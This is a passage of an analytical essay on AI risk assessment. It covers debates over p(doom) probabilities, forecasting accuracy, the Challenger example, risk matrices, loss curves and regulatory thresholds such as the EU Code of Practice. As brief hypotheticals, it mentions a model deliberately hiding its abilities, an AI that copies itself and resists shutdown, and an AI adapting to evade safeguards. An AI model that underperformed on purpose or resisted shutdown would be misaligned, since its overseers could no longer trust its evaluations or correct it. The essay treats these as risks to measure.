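The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that people can sensibly give probabilities for events that happen only once, such as a particular election. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, but they argue that nobody has justified any particular probability of human extinction from AI well enough for a government to act on it. If they predicted an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for evidence before preparing. A government that stops companies from releasing their models openly burdens people who may doubt the danger, so it owes them an explanation, which a forecaster's hunch doesn't provide.

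The simplest way to justify a probability is to count similar cases, as a car insurer does with past accidents. Statisticians call the group of similar cases a reference class. Choosing one always takes judgement, but for car accidents a different sensible choice might change the estimate by only 20%. Greece's possible exit from the euro was harder to classify, because it could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. For AI extinction, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution or accidents with mass deaths as the reference class. None of these helps much with the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

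A forecaster could instead rely on a tested theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, although nobody has recorded one, by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technical progress and government action, and no comparable theory covers either.

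The remaining basis for such a probability is the personal judgement of people with a good forecasting record. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found the same kind of speculation other people engage in, with no quantitative models behind it. They think a record of accurate election forecasts doesn't make somebody credible about AI extinction, any more than it would about aliens.

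Accuracy scores can fail to reveal large errors in forecasts of very rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never answers below 1%. That forecaster exaggerates every risk below 1%, sometimes ten-thousandfold. Yet by one calculation, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts before the other forecaster had a 95% chance of a better Brier score.

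This figure depends on an inefficient test, in which the two forecasters answer different questions and only 1% of the questions concern rare events. If they answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough. If those questions were also all about events with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about 800 would be enough. Researchers could catch this bias with a large tournament about rare events, such as bank failures and bridge collapses, but they still couldn't show that skill at forecasting bank failures carries over to forecasting human extinction from AI. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers don't yet know how accuracy declines on less ordinary questions, even for AI forecasters that match the best humans on ordinary ones.

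Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters may also have reasons to err in the other direction, but set these aside because people use the high estimates to justify restrictions. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

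### The objection in 2026

The later critics mostly repeat this argument. Shendruk adds the argument that combining forecasts can't help, because an average of baseless numbers is also baseless. Averaging does cancel errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everybody shares, and nobody can tell how much of the error in p(doom) estimates is shared.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects that no outcome could show that a 30% p(doom) was mistaken. The essay contrasts such numbers with a calculation by John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish records in 1662 to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children died before age six. If Graunt had doubled the figure, anyone with the same records could have corrected it.

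The contrast is fair for moderate estimates, but less so for extreme ones with a deadline. If one person gives a 95% chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 10%, survival until then would be good evidence against the first estimate, because it is 18 times as likely under the second (90% against 5%). An estimate without a deadline can't be tested even in this way. Pinker (2026) points out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three without giving dates.

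Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many unsubstantiated claims and speculative calculations. They argue that nobody can prove or disprove the futures these papers describe, only judge how plausible they are. But judging plausibility still involves some judgment of likelihood. A regulator who finds one future more plausible than another and prepares for it first has ranked the two by likelihood, without saying how much more likely one is.

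*Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) adds an example to Gold's complaint that the public mistakes such numbers for expert estimates. If a financial adviser told a client that a portfolio had a 0.05% chance of going bust, and later admitted guessing, the client would be angry even if the adviser had sincerely believed the number.

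### Refusing to give a number

The usual reply is that governments have to act on some view of the risk, even if they don't state it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that analysts routinely have to use imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. It is worth its cost on average if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%, since half of 0.2% of $1 trillion is $1 billion. A minister who understands these figures and rejects the measure on cost grounds acts as if the chance were lower than that, even if they never mention a probability.

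But the decision shows only which side of 0.2% the minister is on. The minister could think the risk is 0.1% or one in a billion. So people who refuse to state a number still have an implicit view, though it may be much vaguer than a percentage. Cosmos Institute correctly observes that governments pay for pandemic preparations without a headline probability for the next pandemic. But governments still have to decide how much to spend, and an official who thought another pandemic nearly impossible would spend far less.

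### Evidence about something that has never happened

An observation can also bear on an unprecedented event if it is more likely when the event is coming than when it isn't. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 20%. Testers then find that a leading model deliberately hides its abilities. Both people judge this finding to be three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, so they triple their odds. The first estimate rises to 2.9% and the second to 43%.

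Both have learned something, but their estimates still differ by a factor of 15. People can use evidence like this to decide how much to revise an estimate, but not to choose the initial one, and the factor of three is itself a judgement. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that forecasts of AI extinction mostly reflect people's initial views. Strong evidence could overcome that difference, but there hasn't been enough of it.

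People can also check whether some of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe have happened. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, recalls that researchers used to debate whether people would build AI agents, connect them to the internet and let them run without supervision. People now do all three. Suppose someone had given each of those steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and a 4% chance that catastrophe would follow them. Their overall estimate would have been 0.5%, but it would now be 4% because the steps have happened.

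Checks can also lower an estimate. If a catastrophe requires an AI that can copy itself and survive attempts to shut it down, and there is a 2% chance that anyone builds one by 2030, the chance of that catastrophe by then can't be above 2%, however little we know about the other steps.

Sceptics' claims can be checked in the same way. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) recalls a 2022 debate about simple sums that GPT-3 got wrong. Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures, but GPT-4 did. That counts against one argument for low risk, though it is only weak evidence that AI will kill people.

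Cosmos Institute accepts that researchers can test individual steps, but objects that no model connects those steps to a probability of extinction. The objection is correct for the 4% in the example, which would still be a guess even if every earlier step were settled.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA's engineers had to estimate the risk of a disaster that had never happened to the Space Shuttle, and its later record shows roughly how well they did. NASA's managers told the commission that investigated the 1986 *Challenger* explosion that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. According to Price, when the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*, a rate of about 1 in 68.

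If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing at least two in 135 would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. The losses show that the managers' figure was far too low, but they don't prove that the engineers had the exact figure, since two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any risk from about 0.2% to 5%.

Flight records alone could not have settled this before *Challenger*. All 24 earlier flights had returned, but there was a 79% chance of that even if the engineers were right. The engineers were worth trusting because they knew how the parts behaved. The night before the launch, engineers who worked on the booster rockets' rubber seals argued for hours that it was too cold to fly safely, citing data on how cold affected the seals.

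Feynman collected the engineers' estimates after the Challenger explosion, which may have made them more pessimistic. A fairer test uses only the 110 flights that followed, one of which ended in disaster. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight still makes exactly one loss more than 300 times as likely as management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 does, though NASA changed the Shuttle after the explosion.

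The example shows that an estimate can mean something even if the disaster has never happened, but not that p(doom) estimates are any good. The engineers had designed and tested the parts, and other rockets had failed before. Price acknowledges that expertise was unusually clear-cut here. Nobody has designed a superintelligence, and AI researchers understand the systems they train much less well than engineers understood rubber seals.

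### What makes AI harder to forecast

A Shuttle built in 1985 was much the same machine in 1986, but AI systems can change a great deal before a study of them is finished. Cotra cites a METR trial that found the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, programmers dropped out or changed the tasks they worked on because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI. A ten-year forecast has to account for many such changes, and for systems that can't be tested yet because they don't exist.

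Unlike rubber seals, criminals who use AI will look for whatever the defenders have neglected, so a safeguard that stops 90% of attacks this year may stop far fewer next year. An AI system with aims of its own could adapt in the same way.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a 10% estimate frightens governments into action and the risk falls to 3%, the original forecast may have been right at the time. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains why this problem is worse for AI than for asteroids. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes, then work out how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no clear baseline without intervention, because companies work on controlling their models as part of making a product people will buy.

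Separate estimates for different policy scenarios reduce this problem, but they are harder to check because governments will try only one of the policies. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the open problems for AI forecasters.

Finally, there may be routes to catastrophe that no one has thought of. A leak term can allow for them, but an assessment can also be wrong in other ways.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

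Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for any serious flaw in an assessment. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, P(not A) is the probability that the argument contains a serious flaw, and P(X|not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if it does. A safety report normally calculates only P(X|A).

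Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. It looks careful, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance:

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is sound | 0.000000001 × 0.999 | about 1 in a billion |
| The argument is flawed | 0.001 × 0.001 | 1 in a million |
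| Total | | just over 1 in a million |

The total is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. The report's figure hardly affects the total, which would still be about one in a million if that figure were one in a trillion.

One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

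Arguments can fail in three ways. The underlying theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing that radioactivity heats it. The theory may be adequate but the model of the particular case may be wrong, as in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, where the designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Or the calculation may contain a mistake, such as the mix-up of imperial and metric units that caused NASA to lose a Mars probe in 1999. If the chances of getting the theory, model and calculation right are 99%, 95% and 99%, each assuming the earlier ones are right, the argument has a 93% chance of being sound.

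Physicists faced this problem when they assessed whether a particle collider in New York could create matter that would destroy the Earth. Their safety analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year. If each of its roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later found a flaw. The analysis treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected limit was even lower, so this flaw had not made the analysis understate the risk, but the collider had run for five years before anyone knew that.

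*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. No human argument is reliable enough to justify such a low overall probability.

For AI, the formula matters most for very low estimates. The median superforecaster in 2022 gave a one-in-a-million chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2030. If there were a 1% chance that the reasoning behind that estimate was seriously flawed, and the risk in that case were 1%, the overall probability would be about 1 in 10,000. However, forecasters may already have allowed for their own mistakes, and applying the formula would then count the same doubt twice.

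Figures near 100% shrink for the same reason. If the argument for Yampolskiy's 99.99% had a 5% chance of being wrong, and the risk were 20% in that case, the overall figure would be 96%.

A small chance of error barely affects a 10% estimate, but arguments about superintelligence are much less secure than physics papers. If the argument for 10% is as likely to be wrong as right, the total depends heavily on the probability one would assign without that argument. The total is 5.5% if that probability is 1%, and 20% if it is 30%. Neither the formula nor the original argument can provide this fallback figure. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise say that no model can estimate the risk that would remain if the model were wrong.

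Independent arguments make a risk estimate more reliable than extra decimal places do. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team assess the risk while another tries to prove that the danger is real, and testing the method on smaller, more common disasters. Harford sees the same advantage in forecasting smaller losses from AI, since people can observe them and they might be informative about larger ones.

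### Alternatives to a single number

Since Frank Knight in 1921, economists have distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. Analysts now use "deep uncertainty" for cases in which experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on how to model the problem. In these cases, analysts have several ways to avoid giving a single probability.

An invented example shows what each of these loses. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $10 trillion. A government can do nothing, require testing (which costs $1 billion and prevents a fifth of the risk), or impose strict limits on development (which cost $200 billion and prevent four-fifths). The table gives the cost of each policy plus the remaining average loss, in billions of dollars.

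| Policy | If the risk is 0.01% | If it is 1% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Require testing | 1.8 | 81 | 801 |
| Impose strict limits | 200.2 | 220 | 400 |

Strict limits become cheaper than testing once the risk is above about 3.3%.

The government's advisers could report a range for the risk, from 0.01% to 10%. This would convey their uncertainty, but each of the three policies is the cheapest somewhere in that range. They could also say how likely each part of the range is. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, prefers such a distribution because averages mislead when estimates span several orders of magnitude. But if the three risk levels are equally likely, the overall chance of the disaster is their average, 3.7%, and strict limits are the cheapest policy on average. The average is just as good as the distribution for choosing a policy today, but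 the distribution better shows how much the government could gain from more research.

Order-of-magnitude bands would have been enough to expose the dispute over the Shuttle, where the two sides' estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. They would not settle the choice here, because the switch from testing to strict limits comes at 3.3%, inside the band from 1% to 10%. Two advisers could agree on that band and still recommend different policies.

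Philosophers and statisticians who favour imprecise probability use the set of all values that the evidence doesn't rule out, without weighting them. The simplest rule is to prefer one policy to another only if it is better at every value in the set. If the set runs from 0.01% to 10%, no policy is better than another at every value, so the rule gives no answer. A government could instead prepare for the worst value in the set, but then whoever supplies the highest estimate decides the policy. Including 0% in the set creates another problem, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero.

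The government could look for a policy that does reasonably well whatever the risk turns out to be. Cosmos Institute suggests funding several approaches at once, starting with cheap, reversible measures, and setting thresholds of observable harm that would trigger further action. Considering different scenarios can also reveal questions that a forecast leaves out. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops.

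Testing looks sensible at every level of risk, but far too weak at the highest. It costs $0.8 billion more than doing nothing if the risk is 0.01%, and is the cheapest choice if the risk is 1%. If the risk is 10%, it costs $401 billion more than strict limits.

This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion. Another reader, commenting under their essay, asks why governments should check only that a policy helps if the risk is negligible, and not also that it is adequate if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. That may be true, but it is a claim about the probability of an unprecedented event, and needs as much support as Hubinger's claim.

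### Which parts of the objection stand

A probability for an unprecedented event has some meaning. Someone who puts the risk at 10% will make sacrifices that someone who puts it at one in a million will refuse, and evidence can change both estimates. At the least, other people can use a stated number to find out what the speaker would give up to avoid the danger.

The claim that probabilities for unprecedented events are unreliable is much stronger than the claim that they are meaningless. No reference class or tested theory can decide between 1% and 10% for AI extinction, and no forecaster has a track record on sufficiently similar events. An assessor who publishes "6.3%" is claiming a precision that nobody has, since informed people disagree even about the order of magnitude.

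Whether policy should be based on such numbers depends on the policy. A single p(doom) is too weak by itself to justify or dismiss a costly restriction, because a modest change in the estimate could reverse the decision. Testing, in the example, is cheap enough to pay for itself at any risk above 0.05%. For a measure like that, a government needs only to decide whether the risk is above that level, which is much easier than deciding whether it is 3% or 4%.

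Cotra, who is far more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor, sympathises with their wish to keep policy close to established science, because looser standards could also allow vaccine bans. But scientists can take decades to agree. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, roughly eighty years before a consensus formed. If AI could become dangerous within ten years, waiting for a consensus is also risky.

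The objection is also weaker for more ordinary harms. Hospitals have suffered shutdowns before, and the FBI counts losses from cybercrime every year, so assessors can compare their estimates of those harms with what happens and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Their argument is a reason to distrust precise odds of extinction, but a well-supported 3% estimate for a hospital shutdown still deserves attention.

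## Combining severity and likelihood, and judging what is tolerable

The hospital group's board now has an estimate: a 3% chance of a shutdown that would cause five deaths and cost $40 million. It also has to think about fires, strikes and faulty equipment, and it can't pay to prevent everything. To choose which risks to reduce, the board needs a way to combine likelihood with severity, and a standard for how much risk is too much.

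### How a risk matrix works

Most organisations use a risk matrix, a grid that gives a rating for each combination of likelihood band and severity band. Assessors choose the bands, colour the cells, place each risk in a cell and deal with the risks in red cells first. The most common size in the oil and gas industry is five rows by five columns, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*. Britain's National Risk Register also uses five bands each for likelihood and severity, and its likelihood bands start at 0%, 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%.

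A smaller matrix, for financial losses over five years, might look like this:

| Likelihood | Under $100 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Over $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 10% to 50% | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Under 10% | Green | Green | Yellow |

Green usually means acceptable, yellow means "monitor, reduce if possible", and red means that somebody must act.

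People can fill in a matrix in an afternoon without knowing any statistics. Julian Talbot (2018), who defends the method, adds that it keeps a workshop on track and that the discussion it prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating. That may well be true, but JPT summarises work by engineers who looked for published studies showing that matrices improve decisions and found none.

### Cox's criticisms

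In the best-known criticism of the method, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many pairs get the same colour even when one risk is far larger. JPT gives the example of a matrix that labels every loss above $20 million "catastrophic", which puts a loss just over that amount in the same category as BP's losses of around $50 billion from the Macondo oil well blowout.

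A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. In the matrix above, an 11% chance of losing $9 billion is yellow, while a 51% chance of losing $110 million is red. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of $990 million for the yellow risk and $56 million for the red one. If the chance of losing $9 billion were 9% instead of 11%, that risk would be green, with an expected loss of $810 million.

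Errors like this are most common when severe events are rare and mild ones are frequent. Suppose likelihood and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, scores above 0.5 count as "high", and each risk's two scores add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is high on one scale, so it is rated "medium", although the product of its scores is only 0.09. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low on both scales, so it is rated "low", although its product is 0.14. Under these assumptions every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so a board would set better priorities by choosing at random than by using the ratings. AI risks roughly follow this pattern, since small frauds happen daily and no AI system has yet killed a million people.

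Colours are also a poor guide to spending. Suppose $1 million could cut either the chance of the $110 million loss from 51% to 49% or the chance of the $9 billion loss from 11% to 10.5%. The second option saves $45 million on average, compared with $2.2 million for the first, but only the first changes a risk's colour, from red to yellow.

Finally, two people can put the same risk in different cells of the matrix without either making a mistake, because the matrix has no rule for uncertain losses. If an attack would probably cost $50 million but might cost $5 billion, one assessor may use the likely cost and another the worst case.

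Some organisations number the bands and multiply the numbers, which adds a further error. The numbers show only order, like places in a race, so multiplying them has no meaning. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. The car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, which multiply to 6, while the plane scores 4 and 1, which multiply to 4. The car therefore ranks higher, although it leaks only 26 litres a year and the plane leaks 200. The paper puts the car's leak at about 100 litres a year, which understates the error in the ranking.

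Weighted scores have the same problem. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army matrix that weights severity at 0.6 and likelihood at 0.4, without explanation. A catastrophe that "almost never" happens scores 2.8, the same as a "highly likely" event with marginal consequences.

### What defenders reply, and rules that limit the damage

Defenders argue that the errors are less common in practice than in theory. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested this on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix never ranked a larger risk below a smaller one. Mistakes appeared only when the researchers added invented infections that fitted the same trend. This is only mild reassurance, because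 the matrix put ten of the 12 infections in the "low" category, even though the largest risk in that category was a thousand times the smallest. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

A more modest defence of the matrix is that it is useful for comparing problems within one system. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends it for that purpose but warns that it is not effective for understanding absolute risk. This would rule out using a matrix to decide whether an AI model is safe enough to release.

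Cox also worked out how to colour a matrix so that every red risk is larger than every green one, and Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof. The matrix needs at least three colours, because a red cell must never share an edge with a green one. Suppose a red cell and a green cell both cover losses of $1 million to $2 million and meet at a likelihood of 50%. A 49% chance of losing $2 million would be green and a 51% chance of losing $1 million would be red, although the green risk is almost twice as large. Cox showed that, under two more conditions, the left column and bottom row must be green. In a matrix with three rows and three columns, only the top right cell can then be red, and the three remaining cells are yellow.

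If we recolour the financial matrix this way, the 11% chance of losing $9 billion and the 51% chance of losing $110 million both become yellow. This removes the incorrect ranking, but the matrix no longer shows which risk is greater.

The rules also assume that losses have an upper limit. The right-hand column of the financial matrix has none, so a 9% chance of losing $1 trillion would fall in the bottom row and be rated green. An assessor of catastrophic risks can avoid this by using bands that start above zero and grow by a fixed ratio, such as ten, on both scales. The assessor can then add the band numbers instead of multiplying them. With a ratio of ten, moving up one band on either scale makes the risk about ten times larger. Each cell still covers a hundredfold range of expected losses, so the original estimates should appear beside the colour.

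The labels on a risk matrix also affect how well people understand it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. In one, people who saw a standard matrix correctly answered an average of 7.6 of 18 questions about comparing risks, and people who read a short paragraph instead answered 7.2, which is not a significant difference. In the other, everyone was told that each band represented a fivefold increase. Labelling the bands 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4, a large gain for such a simple change, though people still got more than 40% of the questions wrong.

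### Why an average severity score misleads

The charts from the MIT Delphi study avoid coloured cells, but they treat severity levels as numbers. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, experts give 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% to the five levels from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Weighting the level numbers by those percentages gives an average severity of 2.55.

A very different risk can have the same average. The table below adds an invented risk B and uses an assumed typical number of deaths for each severity level, consistent with the study's scale.

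| Level | Assumed deaths | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | 0 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 Minor | 0 | 30% | 35% |
| 3 Substantial | 10 | 30% | 45% |
| 4 Severe | 10,000 | 15% | 10% |
| 5 Catastrophic | 2 million | 5% | 0% |
| Average severity | | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Expected deaths | | about 101,500 | about 1,000 |

Risk A has a hundred times as many expected deaths. The average doesn't show this because it treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no bigger than the step from negligible to minor. If a typical catastrophe killed 100 million people instead of two million, the ratio would be about 5,000, but the average severity would not change.

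The chart's other axis adds to the problem because it shows the probability of substantial harm or worse, which is 50% for risk A and 55% for risk B. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* tells readers that points further up and to the right are more severe and more likely, so readers would conclude that risk B deserves more attention.

Expected deaths are an imperfect replacement for the average severity score, because nearly all of risk A's total comes from multiplying 5% by two million, and both numbers are very uncertain. The average score is stable and may fairly summarize how worried experts are, but it doesn't measure how much harm they expect.

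### A curve instead of a cell

Krisper recommends replacing the matrix with a loss-exceedance curve, which shows the probability of losing at least a given amount within the horizon. The hospital group's event tree gives three points on this curve: a 12% chance of losing at least $100,000 to a break-in, a 6% chance of losing at least $5 million, and a 3% chance of losing at least $40 million.

The curve contains the expected loss as well, because that is the area under it:

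E[L] = ∫ P(L > x) dx, for x from zero upwards

Here L is the loss and P(L > x) is the probability that it exceeds x. For the hospital group, the area is 12% of the first $100,000, plus 6% of the next $4.9 million, plus 3% of the next $35 million, or about $1.36 million a year. A board that saw only that average might set aside $1.36 million, although the group has a 6% chance of losing at least $5 million.

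The two risks with the same average severity have clearly different curves:

| Level of harm | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial or worse | 50% | 55% |
| Severe or worse | 20% | 10% |
| Catastrophic | 5% | 0% |

Risk B is more likely to do some substantial harm, and risk A is more likely to do enormous harm. Which is worse depends on how much someone minds disasters compared with smaller losses, and readers of the table can decide that for themselves. The levels only have to be in the right order, so assessors can also use the table for harms to privacy or democracy, where nobody can say how many times worse one level is than the next.

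A decision-maker can draw a second curve showing the highest likelihood they will accept at each level of severity. If a government accepted a 60% chance of substantial harm, 15% of severe harm and 0.01% of catastrophic harm, risk B would be within all three limits and risk A would exceed two.

Many published AI forecasts are single points on curves like these. The LEAP experts gave a 62% chance of at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 2% chance of the death of a tenth of humanity. These points are far apart on roughly the same curve, and asking about a few thresholds in between, such as 10,000 and one million deaths, would fill in the gap. The most severe end of the curve will always be the least reliable because it has the least data, so assessors should draw it as a wide band.

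### Why risks can't simply be added

An assessor cannot add up coloured cells to get a total for many risks. Vatanpour and colleagues quote a warning in an international standard that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. In the financial matrix, a 20% chance of losing $5 billion is yellow. If an assessor splits it into ten scenarios, each with a 2% chance of the same loss, all ten are green, although the total danger is the same.

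Probabilities can be combined, but they give only a range unless we know how the events are related. The chance that at least one of several events happens is no lower than the chance of the most likely one and no higher than the sum of all their chances, capped at 100%. For 18 risks at 10% each, it is 10% if all 18 always happen together, 85% if they are independent, and 100% if ten of them never overlap, because those ten then cover every possible future.

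AI risks probably share causes, which puts the chance that at least one happens below 85%. Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers neglect safety, and that each risk has a 19% chance of happening if they do and a 1% chance if they don't. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls to 57%.

The sum of 180% means an average of 1.8 catastrophes, however the risks are related. If all 18 always happen together, there is a 10% chance of 18 catastrophes and a 90% chance of none, which also averages 1.8. Expected losses can also be added, provided no loss is counted twice. Wisakanto and colleagues offer a workbook that combines all of an AI system's rated risks into a report card, and anyone reading such a total should check how it handles overlap.

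### How other industries decide what is tolerable

Measuring a risk doesn't settle whether to accept it. Wall argues that the colours in a risk matrix are an attempt to show how the decision-maker feels about the possible outcomes, which neither axis captures. Older industries often make the judgement about what to accept explicit by setting a risk threshold, a level of risk above which action is required.

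Aviation regulators require that any aircraft system failure that would cause a catastrophe be extremely improbable, which they interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this figure from past accidents. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them, or about one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided that rate among them. The limit therefore applies to each type of failure, not to crashes as a whole.

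British safety law instead requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means they must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a new defence would prevent half of the hospital group's long shutdowns. If we value each death at $10 million, a shutdown does $90 million of harm, so reducing the annual risk by 1.5 percentage points is worth $1.35 million a year. If the defence costs $2 million a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the British rule, the group would probably still have to buy it, because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

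British regulators combine this rule with fixed limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the limits for nuclear plants, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

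Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them use probabilities but also demand firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Engineers can sometimes prove that a design rules out a particular failure, but developers can't yet offer comparable proofs about large AI models, so AI regulation depends more on uncertain probabilities.

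### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds for AI

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, that requires the developer to have specified safeguards in place. A risk threshold is a limit on harm, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people.

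Testers can check directly whether a model has reached a capability threshold, but the risk from that capability can change after the developer sets the threshold, for instance if more people try to misuse it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

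As an invented example, suppose the limit is a 0.1% chance per year of a certain kind of attack, and a model of harm predicts 50 attempts a year. If an AI that can solve only moderately hard hacking tasks gives each attempt a 0.001% chance of success, the yearly risk is about 0.05%, which is within the limit. If an AI that solves the hardest tasks raises the chance to 0.01% per attempt, the yearly risk is about 0.5%, five times the limit. The capability threshold should therefore be set at the ability to solve the hardest tasks, and a developer whose AI reaches it needs safeguards that stop at least 80% of attempts.

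The result is only as reliable as the model of harm. If there were 500 attempts a year instead of 50, even the weaker AI would exceed the limit. But a company that sets a capability threshold without such a calculation is still assuming some number of attempts, and outsiders can't check that assumption because nobody has written it down.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter must decide in advance how they will judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable. These risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. For each risk, developers must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that their model has not reached, and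 may add estimates of the risk itself. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty. They may continue developing or selling a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

The Code sets no maximum probability of harm, so two companies could both comply while accepting very different risks. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to set such limits. Companies profit from a release, while much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it.

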